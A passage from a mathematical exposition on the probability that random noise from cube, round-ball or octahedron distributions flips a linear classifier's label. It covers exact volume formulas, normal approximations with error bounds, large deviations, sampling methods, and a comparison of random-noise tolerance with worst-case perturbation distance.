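The function sin(x)/x is called sinc. *Multi-Variable Sinc Integrals and Volumes of Polyhedra* (Borwein, Borwein and Mares, 2002) extends the link between sinc integrals and volumes to regions bounded by several pairs of parallel hyperplanes.

Each evaluation of the integrand takes only about d multiplications. The integral can even be replaced by a sum without any loss. Since w·v never exceeds ‖w‖1, one can wind the number line around a circle of circumference L, and as long as L is at least ‖w‖1 + t, no value outside the slab lands inside it. On a circle a Fourier series takes the place of the Fourier integral, and therefore

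P = ½ − t/L − (2/L) Σ over k ≥ 1 of (sin(t xk)/xk)·Π sin(wi xk)/(wi xk), where xk = 2πk/L.

In the running example, we can take L = 8. The terms with even k vanish. Keeping only k = 1 gives P ≈ 0.1952, and adding k = 3 gives P ≈ 0.1946. The full series sums to exactly 7/36 (about 0.1944).

The series becomes more useful as d grows if the classifier spreads its weight over many coordinates, because the product of sincs then falls off rapidly, roughly like exp(−x²‖w‖2²/6). With 3,072 equal weights and a standardised margin of z = 3, about 140 terms reach the limits of double precision, whereas the formula over corners would need enormous integers. If only a few weights are nonzero, the product falls off slowly and the series needs many terms, but the exact sum is then easy because the cube has few relevant corners.

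The integral is a poor way to compute very small probabilities, because it gives P as the difference between two numbers near 1/2. In an example from Marichal and Mossinghoff, t = 1 and the weights are the reciprocals of the odd primes, 1/3, 1/5, 1/7 and so on. The weights from 1/3 to 1/23 add up to less than 1, so no noise in the cube can flip the label, and the integral in the formula for P is exactly π/2. Adding 1/29 takes the sum past 1. A single corner now lies beyond the hyperplane, and the corner formula gives P ≈ 9 × 10^(−13). The integral still equals π/2 to ten decimal places, so computing it to that precision would wrongly suggest that a flip is impossible.

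The oscillating sines also make proofs harder. *On the volume of non-central sections of a cube* (2019) uses a closely related integral for the area of a cut and notes that the oscillation makes useful lower bounds difficult to derive.

### The octahedron

For p = 1, the coordinates of the noise are not independent, but the representation from the previous section reduces the problem to variables that are. It writes v = g/G, where g1, …, gd are independent with density ½·exp(−|s|) and G = |g1| + … + |gd| + Z for an exponential variable Z with mean 1. Rearranged, this says that

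w·g = G·(w·v).

As in the calculation of σ, G is independent of v and has a gamma distribution, here with shape d + 1. We first find the distribution of w·g, which is easy, and then undo the multiplication by G.

The average of cos(x gi) is 1/(1 + x²). For the weighted sum w·g, the corresponding average is therefore the product of the factors 1/(1 + wi²x²). If the nonzero weights all differ, partial fractions turn this product into a sum:

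Π 1/(1 + wi²x²) = Σ Ai/(1 + wi²x²), with Ai = Π over j ≠ i of wi²/(wi² − wj²).

To find Ai, multiply both sides by 1 + wi²x² and then set x² = −1/wi². Each fraction on the right belongs to a single variable wi gi, which exceeds a positive number y with probability ½·exp(−y/wi). Hence

Pr(w·g ≥ y) = ½ Σ Ai exp(−y/wi).

It remains to find a distribution for w·v that gives this result after multiplication by G. The density of G is G^d·exp(−G)/d!. Suppose a candidate for P(t) contains the term (1 − t/wi)₊^d. Replacing t by y/G and averaging over G gives

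∫ from y/wi to ∞ of (G − y/wi)^d·exp(−G)/d! dG = exp(−y/wi),

which is precisely the exponential needed. No other candidate would do, because the average over G is a Laplace transform in disguise, and a Laplace transform determines its function. The flip probability is therefore

P = ½ Σ over wi > t of (1 − t/wi)^d · Π over j ≠ i of wi²/(wi² − wj²).

A zero weight adds no term of its own and multiplies the other terms by 1, but it still counts towards the exponent d.

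In the running example, only the weight 3 exceeds t = 2. Its term is (1/3)³·(9/5)·(9/8) = 3/40, and the flip probability is half of that, P = 3/80 = 0.0375.

Cutting up the octahedron confirms the result. The plane 3v1 + 2v2 + v3 = 2 cuts off the corner (1, 0, 0) and passes through (0, 1, 0). The piece cut off divides into four tetrahedra, one for each combination of signs of v2 and v3. All four share an edge on the line from the corner to the centre. Along this line w·v falls from 3 to 0, so the plane crosses it a third of the way from the corner. The plane also meets the octahedron's four edges from (1, 0, 0). It meets the edge to (0, 1, 0) at its far end, the edge to (0, −1, 0) a fifth of the way along, the edge to (0, 0, 1) halfway along, and the edge to (0, 0, −1) a quarter of the way along.

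Without the cut, each tetrahedron would have volume 1/6. The cut reduces it by the product of the three fractions along its edges, so the total is

(1/6)·(1/3)·(1 + 1/5)·(1/2 + 1/4) = 1/20.

The octahedron has volume 4/3, and (1/20)/(4/3) is again 3/80.

Liu and Tkocz (2019), in *A note on the extremal noncentral sections of the cross-polytope*, use this decomposition for the cross-polytope, the generalization of the octahedron to any dimension, when the hyperplane cuts off a single corner. *Non-central sections of the simplex, the cross-polytope and the cube* (2020) also obtains the area of such a section from the volume of the piece cut off. For hyperplanes that cut off several corners, König (2023), in *Non-central sections of the l_1-ball*, gives the area as a sum with one term for each corner beyond the hyperplane. Integrating this sum over t gives the formula for P. König credits Meyer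 and Pajor with a formula for slabs that implies the area formula, and Brzezinski with a detailed proof by Fourier transform.

In both the cube and the octahedron, each corner beyond the hyperplane contributes one term. The cube has 2^d corners, but the octahedron has only 2d, at most d of which can lie beyond the hyperplane. Computing all the products for the octahedron takes about d² operations, so finding the exact volume doesn't take exponential time. This depends on the octahedron being cut by just one hyperplane. *An FPTAS for the Volume of a V-polytope* cites a result of Khachiyan that the exact volume becomes #P-hard to compute if one adds a single corner to the octahedron and takes the convex hull.

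### Equal and nearly equal weights

If two weights above t are equal, the octahedron formula divides by zero. P itself behaves perfectly well there, because the two infinite terms have opposite signs and their sum has a finite limit. To calculate the limit, define

φ(x) = x^(d/2 − 1)·(√x − t)^d for x > t², and φ(x) = 0 otherwise.

The formula then becomes

P = ½ Σ φ(wi²) / Π over j ≠ i of (wi² − wj²).

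A sum of this form is called a divided difference of φ at the points w1², …, wd². For two points a and b, it is the slope (φ(a) − φ(b))/(a − b). For more points, it is the divided difference of all points but the last, minus that of all points but the first, divided by the first point minus the last. If two points coincide, the derivative φ′(a) replaces the slope. König handles k equal weights in the same way, with a derivative of order k − 1.

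For example, the weights (3, 3, 1) and t = 2 give φ(9) = 3, φ′(9) = 5/3 and φ(1) = 0. The slope of φ between 1 and 9 is 3/8, so the second divided difference is (5/3 − 3/8)/8 = 31/192. The flip probability P is half of that, 31/384, or about 0.081.

Divided differences also connect the octahedron to older work on simplices. Gerber proved that the share of a simplex that a half-space cuts off is a divided difference of a truncated power, taken at the values of the linear function at the corners. The octahedron consists of 2^d simplices, each with one corner at the centre and the others at (±1, 0, …, 0), (0, ±1, 0, …, 0) and so on. Averaging Gerber's expression over all of them gives the octahedron formula a second time, since

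½·(1/(wi − wj) + 1/(wi + wj)) = wi/(wi² − wj²),

and this step collapses the 2^d simplices into at most d terms. *Restricted Hyperplane Sections of the Cross-Polytope and the Simplex* (2026) describes another route for simplices cut through the centre. The area of the cut is proportional to the density at zero of a weighted sum of exponential variables, which contour integration turns into a similar sum of fractions.

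Lasserre (2014), in *Volume of Slices and Sections of the Simplex in Closed Form*, uses Laplace transforms to derive the formula for a cut simplex, and obtains the cube formula the same way. His formula for distinct weights is correct, but the one he prints for two equal weights is wrong because it omits one of the two terms that the derivative produces. For example, every point of the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) satisfies x + y ≤ 1.5, so the formula should give the triangle's area, 0.5, but it gives 1.625.

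Nearly equal weights are more dangerous than equal ones, because a program will return an inaccurate number without warning. For ten weights spaced evenly from 1.00 to 1.09, the largest coefficients Ai are about 10^12 in magnitude, but all ten sum to 1, so double precision loses about twelve of its sixteen digits. A trained classifier with thousands of weights will usually have many that are much closer together.

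High-precision arithmetic deals with this. For weights with a fixed number of digits, the precision needed grows roughly in proportion to d, so the computation is manageable for hundreds of weights and slow but feasible for thousands. High precision also makes a separate treatment of ties unnecessary. Changing each weight by at most η changes w·v by at most η everywhere in the octahedron, because the absolute values of the noise coordinates add up to at most 1. One can therefore separate tied weights by amounts like 10^(−30), compute with enough digits, and bracket the true P between the results for the changed weights at t − η and t + η.

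When all d weights are equal, P can be computed without cancellation. *Efficient reconfiguration, polynomial decompositions and approximate counting* (2026) gives the volume of a slice of the octahedron in this case as a sum of positive terms. Integrating that sum from the threshold to the edge of the octahedron leads to a simple interpretation of P, which the paper does not state. If every weight is 1 and we toss d − 1 fair coins and d biased coins that each land heads with probability (1 + t)/2, P is the probability that the biased coins show no more heads than the fair ones. For three weights and t = 0.5 this is 58/256, or 22.7 per cent, which matches the earlier direct calculation. For another common weight, t is replaced by t divided by that weight.

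### Other values of p

For values of p other than 1, 2 and ∞, there is a comparable formula if only one weight is nonzero. Slicing the ball as in the case p = 2 gives

P = ½·I(1 − h^p; (d − 1)/p + 1, 1/p),

where h is t divided by that weight.

With several nonzero weights, the derivation for the octahedron no longer works. The independent variables now have density proportional to exp(−|s|^p), and the average of cos(x gi) generally has no elementary form. It could be computed numerically, but undoing the random factor, here G^(1/p), would magnify every numerical error. Gunluk's algorithm can handle a cube cut by an ℓp ball for whole numbers p, but it requires constraints that never decrease when a coordinate increases in size. The condition on w·v meets that requirement only when all the noise coordinates have the same sign.

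The usual method is therefore to draw random points from the ball with the four-step recipe given earlier and count how many flip the prediction. The formula for a single nonzero weight gives an exact value for testing this sampler.

| Ball | Exact formula | P in the example | Cost | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | ½·I(1 − h²; (d + 1)/2, 1/2), h = t/‖w‖2 | 0.137 | One function call after computing ‖w‖2 | Very small P: avoid subtracting from 1, and use logarithms |
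| ℓ∞, sum over corners | Σ (s1…sd)(w·s − t)₊^d / (2^d·d!·w1…wd) | 7/36 = 0.194 | Up to 2^(d−1) terms; far fewer for equal or small integer weights | Cancellation; zero weights (drop them) |
| ℓ∞, Pólya's integral | ½ − (1/π)∫ (sin(tx)/x)·Π sin(wi x)/(wi x) dx | 7/36 = 0.194 | About d operations per point; few points if the weight is well spread | Very small P; slow convergence with few nonzero weights |
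| ℓ1 | ½ Σ over wi > t of (1 − t/wi)^d·Π wi²/(wi² − wj²) | 3/80 = 0.0375 | At most d terms, about d² operations | Equal weights (take limits); nearly equal weights (use high precision) |
| Other p | ½·I(1 − h^p; (d − 1)/p + 1, 1/p), for one nonzero weight only | – | One function call; otherwise sampling | Several nonzero weights |

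## Approximating and sampling the probability in high dimension

With thousands of weights, the exact formulas for the cube and the octahedron need care with rounding, and for most other values of p there is no exact formula at all. A much simpler calculation is usually good enough. The weighted sum w·v has mean zero and standard deviation σ‖w‖2. If many coordinates each contribute a little to it, its distribution is close to normal, and then

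P ≈ Q(z), with z = m/(r‖w‖2σ) = (δp/r)·‖w‖q/(‖w‖2σ),

where Q(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z.

The standardised margin z is the product of three factors. The first, δp/r, is the distance to the boundary divided by the noise radius, and is the only one that depends on the point x. The second, ‖w‖q/‖w‖2, depends on how evenly the classifier's weights are spread. For the cube it is ‖w‖1/‖w‖2, which equals 1 if only one weight is nonzero and √d if all weights have the same size. The third, 1/σ, depends on the shape of the ball and the dimension, and is roughly proportional to d^(1/p). For evenly spread weights, the product of the last two factors is a constant times √d, whatever p is.

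The approximate and exact values for the running example, with w = (3, 2, 1), m = 2 and r = 1, are as follows.

| Ball | z | Q(z) | Exact P |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 0.926 | 0.177 | 0.194 |
| ℓ2 | 1.195 | 0.116 | 0.137 |
| ℓ1 | 1.690 | 0.045 | 0.0375 |

That is surprisingly close for a sum of three terms, one of which carries most of the variance.

### Klartag's error bound

Klartag (2007), in *A Berry-Esseen type inequality for convex bodies with an unconditional basis*, proves that the error becomes small when the weight is well spread. For uniform noise in an ℓp ball, his theorem gives

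|P − Q(z)| ≤ C·κ, where κ = (w1⁴ + … + wd⁴)/‖w‖2⁴.

The same constant C works for every p, every dimension, all weights and every noise radius. The ratio κ is 1/d for equal weights and 1 for a single nonzero weight, so we can think of 1/κ as the effective number of weights. If the weights look like draws from a normal distribution, κ is about 3/d, so 3,072 weights have an effective number of roughly 1,024.

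The theorem requires that the noise distribution stay the same when we flip the sign of any coordinate, and that its density be log-concave, meaning that the logarithm of the density is concave. A uniform distribution on a convex set is log-concave, so the uniform distribution on any ℓp ball with p ≥ 1 qualifies.

The proof first fixes the sizes |v1|, …, |vd|. By sign symmetry, the signs are still independent and equally likely to be + or −, so w·v is a sum of terms ±wi|vi|. This sum is nearly normal if no term dominates, and its variance is w1²v1² + … + wd²vd². If this variance changed a lot as the sizes vary, the distribution of w·v would be a mixture of narrow and wide normal distributions, which is not normal. Klartag uses convexity to show that the variance hardly changes. Divided by its average, it has a variance of at most 16κ.

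A sum of coin tosses also jumps between its possible values, so he smooths it by adding a small random variable. He then uses convexity a second time to show that removing this variable has little effect.

Both conditions are necessary. Klartag gives an example of noise that satisfies the symmetry condition but is not log-concave. Choose one coordinate at random, give it a value uniform between −√(3d) and √(3d), and leave all the others at zero. The coordinates are uncorrelated and each has variance 1, but with equal weights the sum is uniform however large d is. (Real salt-and-pepper noise is not log-concave either, so the theorem covers only the ℓ1 model of it.)

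Without symmetry, the weighted sum of the noise can be far from normal. If we rotate the cube so that one of its edges points in the direction (1, 1, …, 1), the noise is still uniform in a convex set, and its coordinates are still uncorrelated with equal variances. But a classifier with equal weights now measures position along that edge, which is uniform rather than nearly normal. For noise without symmetry, theorems of this kind typically show that the sum is nearly normal for most directions of w, which may not include the direction of the given classifier. Meckes and Meckes also note in *The central limit problem for random vectors with symmetries* that without some additional assumption on the noise, there is no hope of naming a specific direction that works.

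The upright cube has the same problem when one weight dominates. If w = (1, 0, …, 0), then κ = 1 and w·v is the first coordinate of the noise, which is uniform between −1 and 1. At δ∞/r = 0.5, P is 0.25 and the approximation gives 0.193. At δ∞/r = 1, no flip is possible, but the approximation gives 0.042. The absolute error never exceeds 0.057, which may be tolerable, but adding coordinates with zero weight does not reduce it.

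The ℓ2 ball is rotationally symmetric, so the error depends only on d, not on κ, and is small in high dimension even when only one weight is nonzero.

### Guarantees with explicit constants

Klartag gives no value for C, although he notes that the constants in his proof are in principle explicit. To get a numerical guarantee, we have to use theorems with a slower rate.

The Berry–Esseen theorem applies to noise from the cube because the coordinates are independent. With the constant 0.7056, quoted by Goldstein and Shao (2009) in *Berry-Esseen bounds for projections of coordinate symmetric random vectors*, the theorem bounds the error by 0.917 times (|w1|³ + … + |wd|³)/‖w‖2³. For equal weights that ratio is 1/√d, whereas Klartag's κ is 1/d. In general, a bound for sums of independent terms can't improve on the 1/√d rate. For example, if each noise coordinate were −r or r with equal probability,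 and all 3,072 weights were equal, the sum would be exactly zero with probability 0.014, and the normal distribution function is continuous, so it can't match a jump of that size.

Goldstein and Shao's theorem requires only sign symmetry and coordinates that are never zero, so it holds for every ℓp ball. Its bound is the sum of two terms. The first is twice the sum of the cubed weights, divided by ‖w‖2³ and multiplied by the third absolute moment of a standardised coordinate. The second is 8.4 times the variance of w1²v1² + … + wd²vd² after that sum is divided by its mean. Meckes and Meckes prove a separate theorem for noise with no preferred direction. For the ℓ2 ball, we calculate from it an error of at most 8/(d − 1).

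*Sharp and explicit Berry–Esseen inequalities over convex sets* (Zhilova, 2026) gives the most recent explicit constants. It bounds the error of the normal approximation for sums of independent random vectors, over all convex sets at once, with a constant below 16.88 in general and below 0.95 for identically distributed numbers.

We can compare the theorems on a classifier with 3,072 weights that look like normal draws. The figures below follow from the published constants.

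| Theorem | Noise | Guaranteed error |
|---|---|---|
| Berry–Esseen, constant 0.7056 | ℓ∞ | 0.026 |
| Goldstein and Shao | ℓ∞ | 0.081 |
| Goldstein and Shao | ℓ1 | 0.16 |
| Meckes and Meckes | ℓ2 | 0.0026 |
| Zhilova, general constant | ℓ∞ | 0.71 |

Zhilova's general bound on the difference between P and Q(z) is 0.71, which is uninformative because both lie between 0 and ½. With equal weights, her smaller constant applies and gives a bound of 0.023, compared with 0.017 from Berry–Esseen. Her theorem is meant for problems in several dimensions. For example, a linear classifier with K classes keeps its label as long as K − 1 linear inequalities all hold, which defines a convex region. A bound for one weighted sum does not cover that case.

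### A correction that estimates the real error

The guarantees are far too pessimistic for noise from a ball. To estimate the actual error, we can add the next term of the standard series for nearly normal sums, which uses the fourth moment:

P ≈ Q(z) + (γ/24)·(z³ − 3z)·exp(−z²/2)/√(2π).

Here γ is the excess kurtosis of w·v, its average fourth power divided by its squared variance, minus 3. A normal variable has γ = 0. From the moments of the three balls we get

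- γ = −(6/5)κ for the cube,
- γ = −6/(d + 4) for the round ball,
- γ = 3(1 + κ)·(d + 1)(d + 2)/((d + 3)(d + 4)) − 3 for the octahedron.

In the running example, the correction raises the estimate for the cube from 0.177 to 0.190 (exact: 0.194) and for the round ball from 0.116 to 0.129 (exact: 0.137). It also raises the estimate for the octahedron from 0.045 to 0.046, slightly further from the exact value. One can't expect much more from the correction in three dimensions. For the 3,072 weights above and noise from the cube, the correction is never larger than 0.00003, about a thousandth of the Berry–Esseen error bound.

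### An example the size of a small image

Take the same classifier with 3,072 normal-looking weights and noise from the cube. For such weights ‖w‖1/‖w‖2 is about √(2d/π), or 44.2, and multiplying by 1/σ = √3 gives

z ≈ 76.6·δ∞/r.

(The factor would be 96 with equal weights and 1.73 with a single nonzero weight.) P is about 0.00006 when r is 20 times δ∞, 0.014 when r is 35 times δ∞, and 0.063 when r is 50 times δ∞.

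The Berry–Esseen error bound of 0.026 is larger than the second of these probabilities and over 400 times the first. Even if the error were known to be below 0.001, a flip probability approximated as 0.00006 could be anywhere from zero to about 0.001. For someone who classifies a million images a day, that range runs from no flips to about a thousand a day.

For rare flips, the relative error matters, and the correction term shows when it becomes large. Once z is well above 2, the relative error is roughly γz⁴/24. In the example with r = 20δ∞, z is 3.83 and the approximation is about 1 per cent too high. At z = 10, it would be more than 50 per cent too high.

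The normal approximation Q(z) has a very large relative error far into the tail. For noise from the ℓ2 ball with d = 3,072 and the boundary at half the noise radius, the exact P is about 10^(−194), while the approximation, with z = 27.7, gives about 10^(−169). The absolute error is negligible, but the approximation overestimates P by a factor of 10^25 because the ball is bounded and a normal distribution is not. For noise from the ℓ1 ball and a classifier with one large weight, it can instead underestimate P, so Q(z) is not an upper bound in general.

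### Upper bounds on the flip probability

Often we only need to know that flips are rarer than some limit. Simple bounds for this hold in every dimension and for all weights. As before, t = m/r, and we take the weights to be non-negative.

For noise from the cube,

P ≤ exp(−z²/2).

To prove it, pick any s > 0. Whenever w·v ≥ t, the number exp(s(w·v − t)) is at least 1, so P is at most its average. Because the coordinates are independent, the average of exp(s w·v) is a product of factors sinh(s wi)/(s wi). The power series of sinh(a)/a has terms a^(2k)/(2k + 1)!, and (2k + 1)! is at least 6^k·k!, so the series is at most exp(a²/6). Hence

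P ≤ exp(−st + s²‖w‖2²/6).

The right-hand side is smallest at s = 3t/‖w‖2², where it equals exp(−3t²/(2‖w‖2²)). Since σ² = 1/3, this is exp(−z²/2). Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the bounds −1 and 1 on each coordinate, gives the much weaker bound exp(−z²/6).

In the image-sized example, the exponential bound at r = 20δ∞ is 0.00065. This is ten times the estimated P, but far tighter than the 0.026 that the Berry–Esseen theorem allows. At r = 35δ∞, the exponential bound is 0.091, which is looser than the 0.041 obtained by adding the Berry–Esseen error to Q(z).

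For the round ball, let h = δ2/r. If h is between 0 and 1, then

P ≤ ½(1 − h²)^(d/2).

As in the exact formula, P is the share of the unit ball that lies in a cap. Take a point of the cap at height u ≥ h, and let y be its sideways distance from the axis, so that u² + y² ≤ 1. Its squared distance from the centre of the cap's flat face is

(u − h)² + y² ≤ (u − h)² + 1 − u² = 1 + h² − 2uh ≤ 1 − h².

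The cap therefore fits inside half a ball of radius √(1 − h²), and the bound is that half-ball's volume as a fraction of the unit ball's volume. For d = 3,072 and h = 0.5, the bound is about 6 × 10^(−193), roughly 40 times the exact value.

For the octahedron, exp(−z²/2) is not a valid bound. With a single nonzero weight and d large, P is about ½·exp(−√2·z), which at z = 6 is several thousand times exp(−18). But the argument for the cube can be adapted. In the sampling recipe v = g/G, the label flips when w·g − tG ≥ 0, and both w·g and G are built from independent exponential variables. Averaging exp(s(w·g − tG)) and writing u = s/(1 + st) gives

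P ≤ (1 − ut)^(d+1) / ((1 − u²w1²)·…·(1 − u²wd²))

for every u from 0 up to, but not including, 1 divided by the largest weight (for t below the largest weight, since otherwise P = 0). One computes the right-hand side for a range of u and keeps the smallest value. In the running example, u = 0.265 gives 0.198, a poor bound on 0.0375, though in three dimensions the bounds for the other balls are no better. If the weight is well spread, the best u is small and the bound comes close to exp(−z²/2). There is no cancellation, so nearly equal weights cause no trouble, unlike in the exact formula.

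### Large deviations

Large-deviation theory is used to find the exact exponent of such tiny probabilities as the dimension grows. In *Large deviations for random projections of ℓp balls*, Gantert, Kim and Ramanan (2015) apply it to the projection of a uniform random point in an ℓp ball onto a random direction. For a classifier, this corresponds to drawing the direction of w at random and letting z grow in proportion to √d as d increases, which keeps δp/r fixed when the weights are evenly spread.

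When they average over directions, the probability falls like exp(−c·d) for p ≥ 2, for some constant c, but only like exp(−c·d^(2p/(2+p))) for p < 2. For the octahedron (p = 1), the latter rate is exp(−c·d^(2/3)). They attribute the difference to the shape of the balls. For p > 2, the points farthest from the centre in ordinary distance are corners where every coordinate is large, so an extreme sum needs all the coordinates to contribute. For p < 2, the farthest points lie on the axes, so one large coordinate is enough.

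These averages are unreliable for a particular classifier because they include the few directions in which one weight is unusually large, and for small p these directions contribute far more than their share of flips. Gantert and colleagues therefore also study a fixed sequence of directions, one for each dimension. For p > 1, almost every sequence has the same exponent, but this is not true for p = 1. One possible reason is that, in the bound for the octahedron, u must stay below 1 divided by the largest weight, so a single weight can limit how small the bound gets.

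Equal weights, the first example most people would try, are among the exceptions even for p > 1 and have their own exponent.

For p = 2 there are no exceptional directions, and the exponent has an explicit formula. *Large deviations for high-dimensional random projections of ℓp^n-balls* (Alonso-Gutiérrez, Prochno and Thäle, 2016) extends the theory to projections onto subspaces and recovers −½·log(1 − y²) as the rate for one dimension. With y = h, this is the exponent in the bound ½(1 − h²)^(d/2), so no bound for the ℓ2 ball can have a better exponential rate.

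Estimating the probability requires the factor in front of the exponential as well as the exponent, because that factor can be large or small. Liao and Ramanan (2020), in *Geometric sharp large deviations for random projections of ℓp^n spheres*, compute the factor for p strictly between 1 and ∞. Unlike the exponent, it depends on the individual weights, except when p = 2. Their theorem is for noise on the surface of the ball, and they note that the formula for the interior is different.

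They test the formula for p = 3 against simulations with 100 draws per estimate. They write the threshold as a multiple a of a natural scale, so z is about 1.13·a·√d. The last column of the table gives the normal approximation for comparison and is not part of their test.

| a | d | Simulation (confidence interval) | Liao and Ramanan's formula | Q(z) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 | 0.32 (0.26 to 0.38) | 0.69 | 0.31 |
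| 0.1 | 420 | 0.0084 (0.0056 to 0.0111) | 0.0113 | 0.0100 |
| 0.1 | 1,220 | 4.4 × 10^(−5) (2.8 to 6.0 × 10^(−5)) | 3.7 × 10^(−5) | 3.7 × 10^(−5) |
| 0.7 | 20 | 5.3 × 10^(−6) (3.4 to 7.2 × 10^(−6)) | 6.8 × 10^(−6) | 2.1 × 10^(−4) |
| 0.7 | 200 | 1.7 × 10^(−43) (0.4 to 2.9 × 10^(−43)) | 2.9 × 10^(−43) | 1.5 × 10^(−29) |

For a = 0.7, the formula's value lies inside the confidence interval every time, though the intervals are wide. The normal approximation is 40 times too high at d = 20 and about 10^14 times too high at d = 200. For a = 0.1, the normal approximation is the better choice. In the first row the formula gives 0.69, although a flip probability can't exceed ½. With only 100 draws, we can't tell whether the formula is accurate to 10 per cent or to 50, but the results show that one needs large-deviation formulas only when z is large compared with roughly the fourth root of d.

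### Counting flips in random draws

Sampling works for every p and needs no theory about the weights. The four-step recipe generates N points, and k/N estimates P, where k is the number of points that flip the prediction. The relative standard error is about 1/√(NP), so reducing it to 10 per cent takes about 100/P draws, which is 7,000 for P = 0.014 and 1.6 million for P = 0.00006.

An estimate needs an interval, and when k is small the usual "plus or minus two standard errors" is unreliable. The exact binomial interval (often called the Clopper–Pearson interval) contains every value of P that the count does not rule out. For 95 per cent confidence, the lower limit is the P at which k or more flips would have a probability of 2.5 per cent. The upper limit is the P at which k or fewer would. Software finds them as

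- the 2.5 per cent point of the beta distribution with parameters k and N − k + 1,
- the 97.5 per cent point of the beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and N − k.

With 14 flips in 1,000 draws, the interval runs from 0.8 to 2.3 per cent. The stated confidence holds only if we fixed N in advance, not if we kept drawing until the result looked good.

If none of the draws flips the prediction, the lower limit is zero, and we usually want a one-sided upper limit. The probability of seeing no flips in N draws is (1 − P)^N, which falls to 5 per cent when P is about 3/N. After 10,000 draws without a flip, we can therefore be 95 per cent confident that P is below 0.0003. Flips may still be possible. In the image-sized example with r = 20δ∞, they are, but 10,000 draws would more often than not contain none.

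Because the ball is symmetric, P is half the probability that |w·v| ≥ t. We can therefore estimate P equally well with half as many draws by counting those that meet this condition, computing the interval for their probability and dividing both limits by 2. With 28 such draws in 1,000, the interval for P is 0.9 to 2.0 per cent. If no draws meet the condition, the upper limit is 1.5/N instead of 3/N. This works only for linear classifiers, because it requires v and −v to move f by equal and opposite amounts.

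### Sampling rare flips

When P is very small, plain counting is inefficient because almost none of the draws flip the prediction. Importance sampling draws the noise from a different distribution that makes flips common, then weights each flip to correct for the change in distribution.

For the cube, we can tilt each coordinate in the direction that hurts the classifier:

1. Choose s so that the tilted noise lands on the boundary on average. This means solving Σ wi·(coth(s wi) − 1/(s wi)) = t. The value 3t/‖w‖2² is a good starting guess.
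2. Draw each vi from the density proportional to exp(s wi vi) on [−1, 1]. If U is uniform on [0, 1] and a = s wi, then vi = log(exp(−a) + U(exp(a) − exp(−a)))/a has this density.
3. If w·v < t, record zero. Otherwise record exp(−s w·v) times the product of all the factors sinh(s wi)/(s wi).
4. Average the recorded numbers.

About half the draws now flip the label. No recorded number can exceed exp(−z²/2), because w·v is at least t on a flip, so the expression in step 3 is at most the one in the proof of the bound. This avoids the usual danger of importance sampling, which is that a few enormous weights distort the average. For P = 0.00006, a calculation with the normal approximation suggests that about 430 draws give 10 per cent accuracy, compared with 1.6 million by plain counting. The recorded numbers are not just zeros and ones, so their standard error replaces the exact binomial interval.

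Liao and Ramanan use the same idea in their simulations for other values of p. They tilt the independent variables gi from the sampling recipe, with one parameter that pushes each gi in the direction of its weight and another that adjusts its size. For p = 3, they had no closed form for some of the functions involved, so each draw took a lot of computation, which is why they stopped at 100. For the octahedron, everything has a closed form. The tilted gi are exponential variables with different rates on the positive and negative sides, and the octahedron's bound again limits each recorded number.

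Multilevel splitting avoids the need to find a good tilt. We choose thresholds that rise from near zero to t, spaced so that perhaps one in ten of the points past each threshold is also past the next. We start with ordinary draws and keep those that pass the first threshold. Then we copy the survivors to restore the original number of points, and move each copy at random within the part of the ball beyond that threshold. We repeat this for each threshold up to t. The estimate of P is the product of the fractions that survived, so a probability of 10^(−12) takes about twelve rounds.

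The main weakness of splitting is that the random movement may not take the copies far enough from their originals. The points in a round are then nearly the same, and the estimate looks more precise than it is. For a linear classifier, the region beyond each threshold is convex, and a simple random walk explores it well. Each step picks a random direction, finds the segment of that line inside the region, and moves to a uniformly random point on the segment. Splitting needs only the value of f at each point, not the weights, so Webb and colleagues could use it in 2019 to estimate failure probabilities of neural networks.

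### Choosing a method

For ℓ2 noise, use the exact formula. For ℓ∞ noise with only a handful of nonzero weights, use the sum over corners.

For ℓ∞ noise with many weights, the first step is to compute κ and z. If κ is below 0.01 and κz⁴ is below 1, the correction term suggests that Q(z) is within about 5 per cent of P, which is close enough for most purposes. Pólya's integral can confirm the value unless P is extremely small. If either condition fails, the integral is the better choice for moderate P, and importance sampling is better for tiny P.

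For ℓ1 noise, the exact formula with high-precision arithmetic is practical for up to several thousand weights. Beyond that, Q(z) with the correction is the better choice. Checking it against a few thousand draws is advisable, both here and for any other p. For p other than 1, sampling is the main method, with importance sampling when flips are too rare for plain sampling to count.

If the question is only whether P is below some limit, the upper bound for that ball is a good first check. If the bound is below the limit, no further calculation is necessary. If it isn't, P may still be below the limit, because the bounds are often too high by a factor of ten or more.

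## How much random noise is tolerated compared with worst-case noise

To find the tolerated radius rε, we solve P = ε for the noise radius. The label flips when w·v is at least m/r, so if a is the value that w·v exceeds with probability ε, the tolerated radius is

rε = m/a.

The number a can come from the exact formulas or from the sorted simulated values described earlier, where it is the value that a fraction 2ε of the draws of |w·v| exceed. The same a applies to every point in a test set.

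An adversary needs only δp = m/‖w‖q. In the ratio of the two radii the margin cancels,

rε/δp = ‖w‖q/a,

so a linear classifier has the same ratio at every point. In high dimension the normal approximation gives a ≈ σ‖w‖2·Φ⁻¹(1−ε), where Φ⁻¹(1−ε) is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability ε. Therefore

rε/δp ≈ ‖w‖q/(σ‖w‖2·Φ⁻¹(1−ε)).

Most of the examples below use ε = 1.5 per cent, for which Φ⁻¹(1−ε) is 2.17.

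In three dimensions, a linear classifier tolerates not much more random noise than worst-case noise. For the running example with w = (3, 2, 1), the exact formulas give a tolerated radius of 1.37 times the distance to the boundary for the cube, 1.17 times for the round ball and 1.33 times for the octahedron. For the round ball in high dimension d, σ is about 1/√d, so the ratio of the tolerated radius to the distance is about √d/Φ⁻¹(1−ε) for any weights.

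Fawzi and colleagues proved this √d gap in their 2015 paper, with explicit constants. For ε below 1/12, the ratio lies between √d/√(2 ln(2/ε)) and √d/√(1−12ε). At ε = 1 per cent, that is 0.31√d to 1.07√d, and the normal approximation gives 0.43√d. They also trained a linear support vector machine to tell handwritten fours from fives, on images scaled to Euclidean length 1. The average distance to the boundary was 0.08, and the average tolerated radius at ε = 1 per cent was 0.97. So the classifier tolerated random noise of about the same length as the image. The measured ratio is about 12, and the normal approximation for 784 pixels also gives 28/2.33 ≈ 12.

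At a fixed dimension, the ratio falls to 1 as ε goes to zero, because the largest radius with no flips is δp. But it falls extremely slowly. In the earlier ℓ2 example with a flip rate of 10^(−194), the radius is still twice the distance to the boundary.

### Bounds for every ball

Theorem 1 of Franceschi and colleagues covers all p from 1 to ∞. Write

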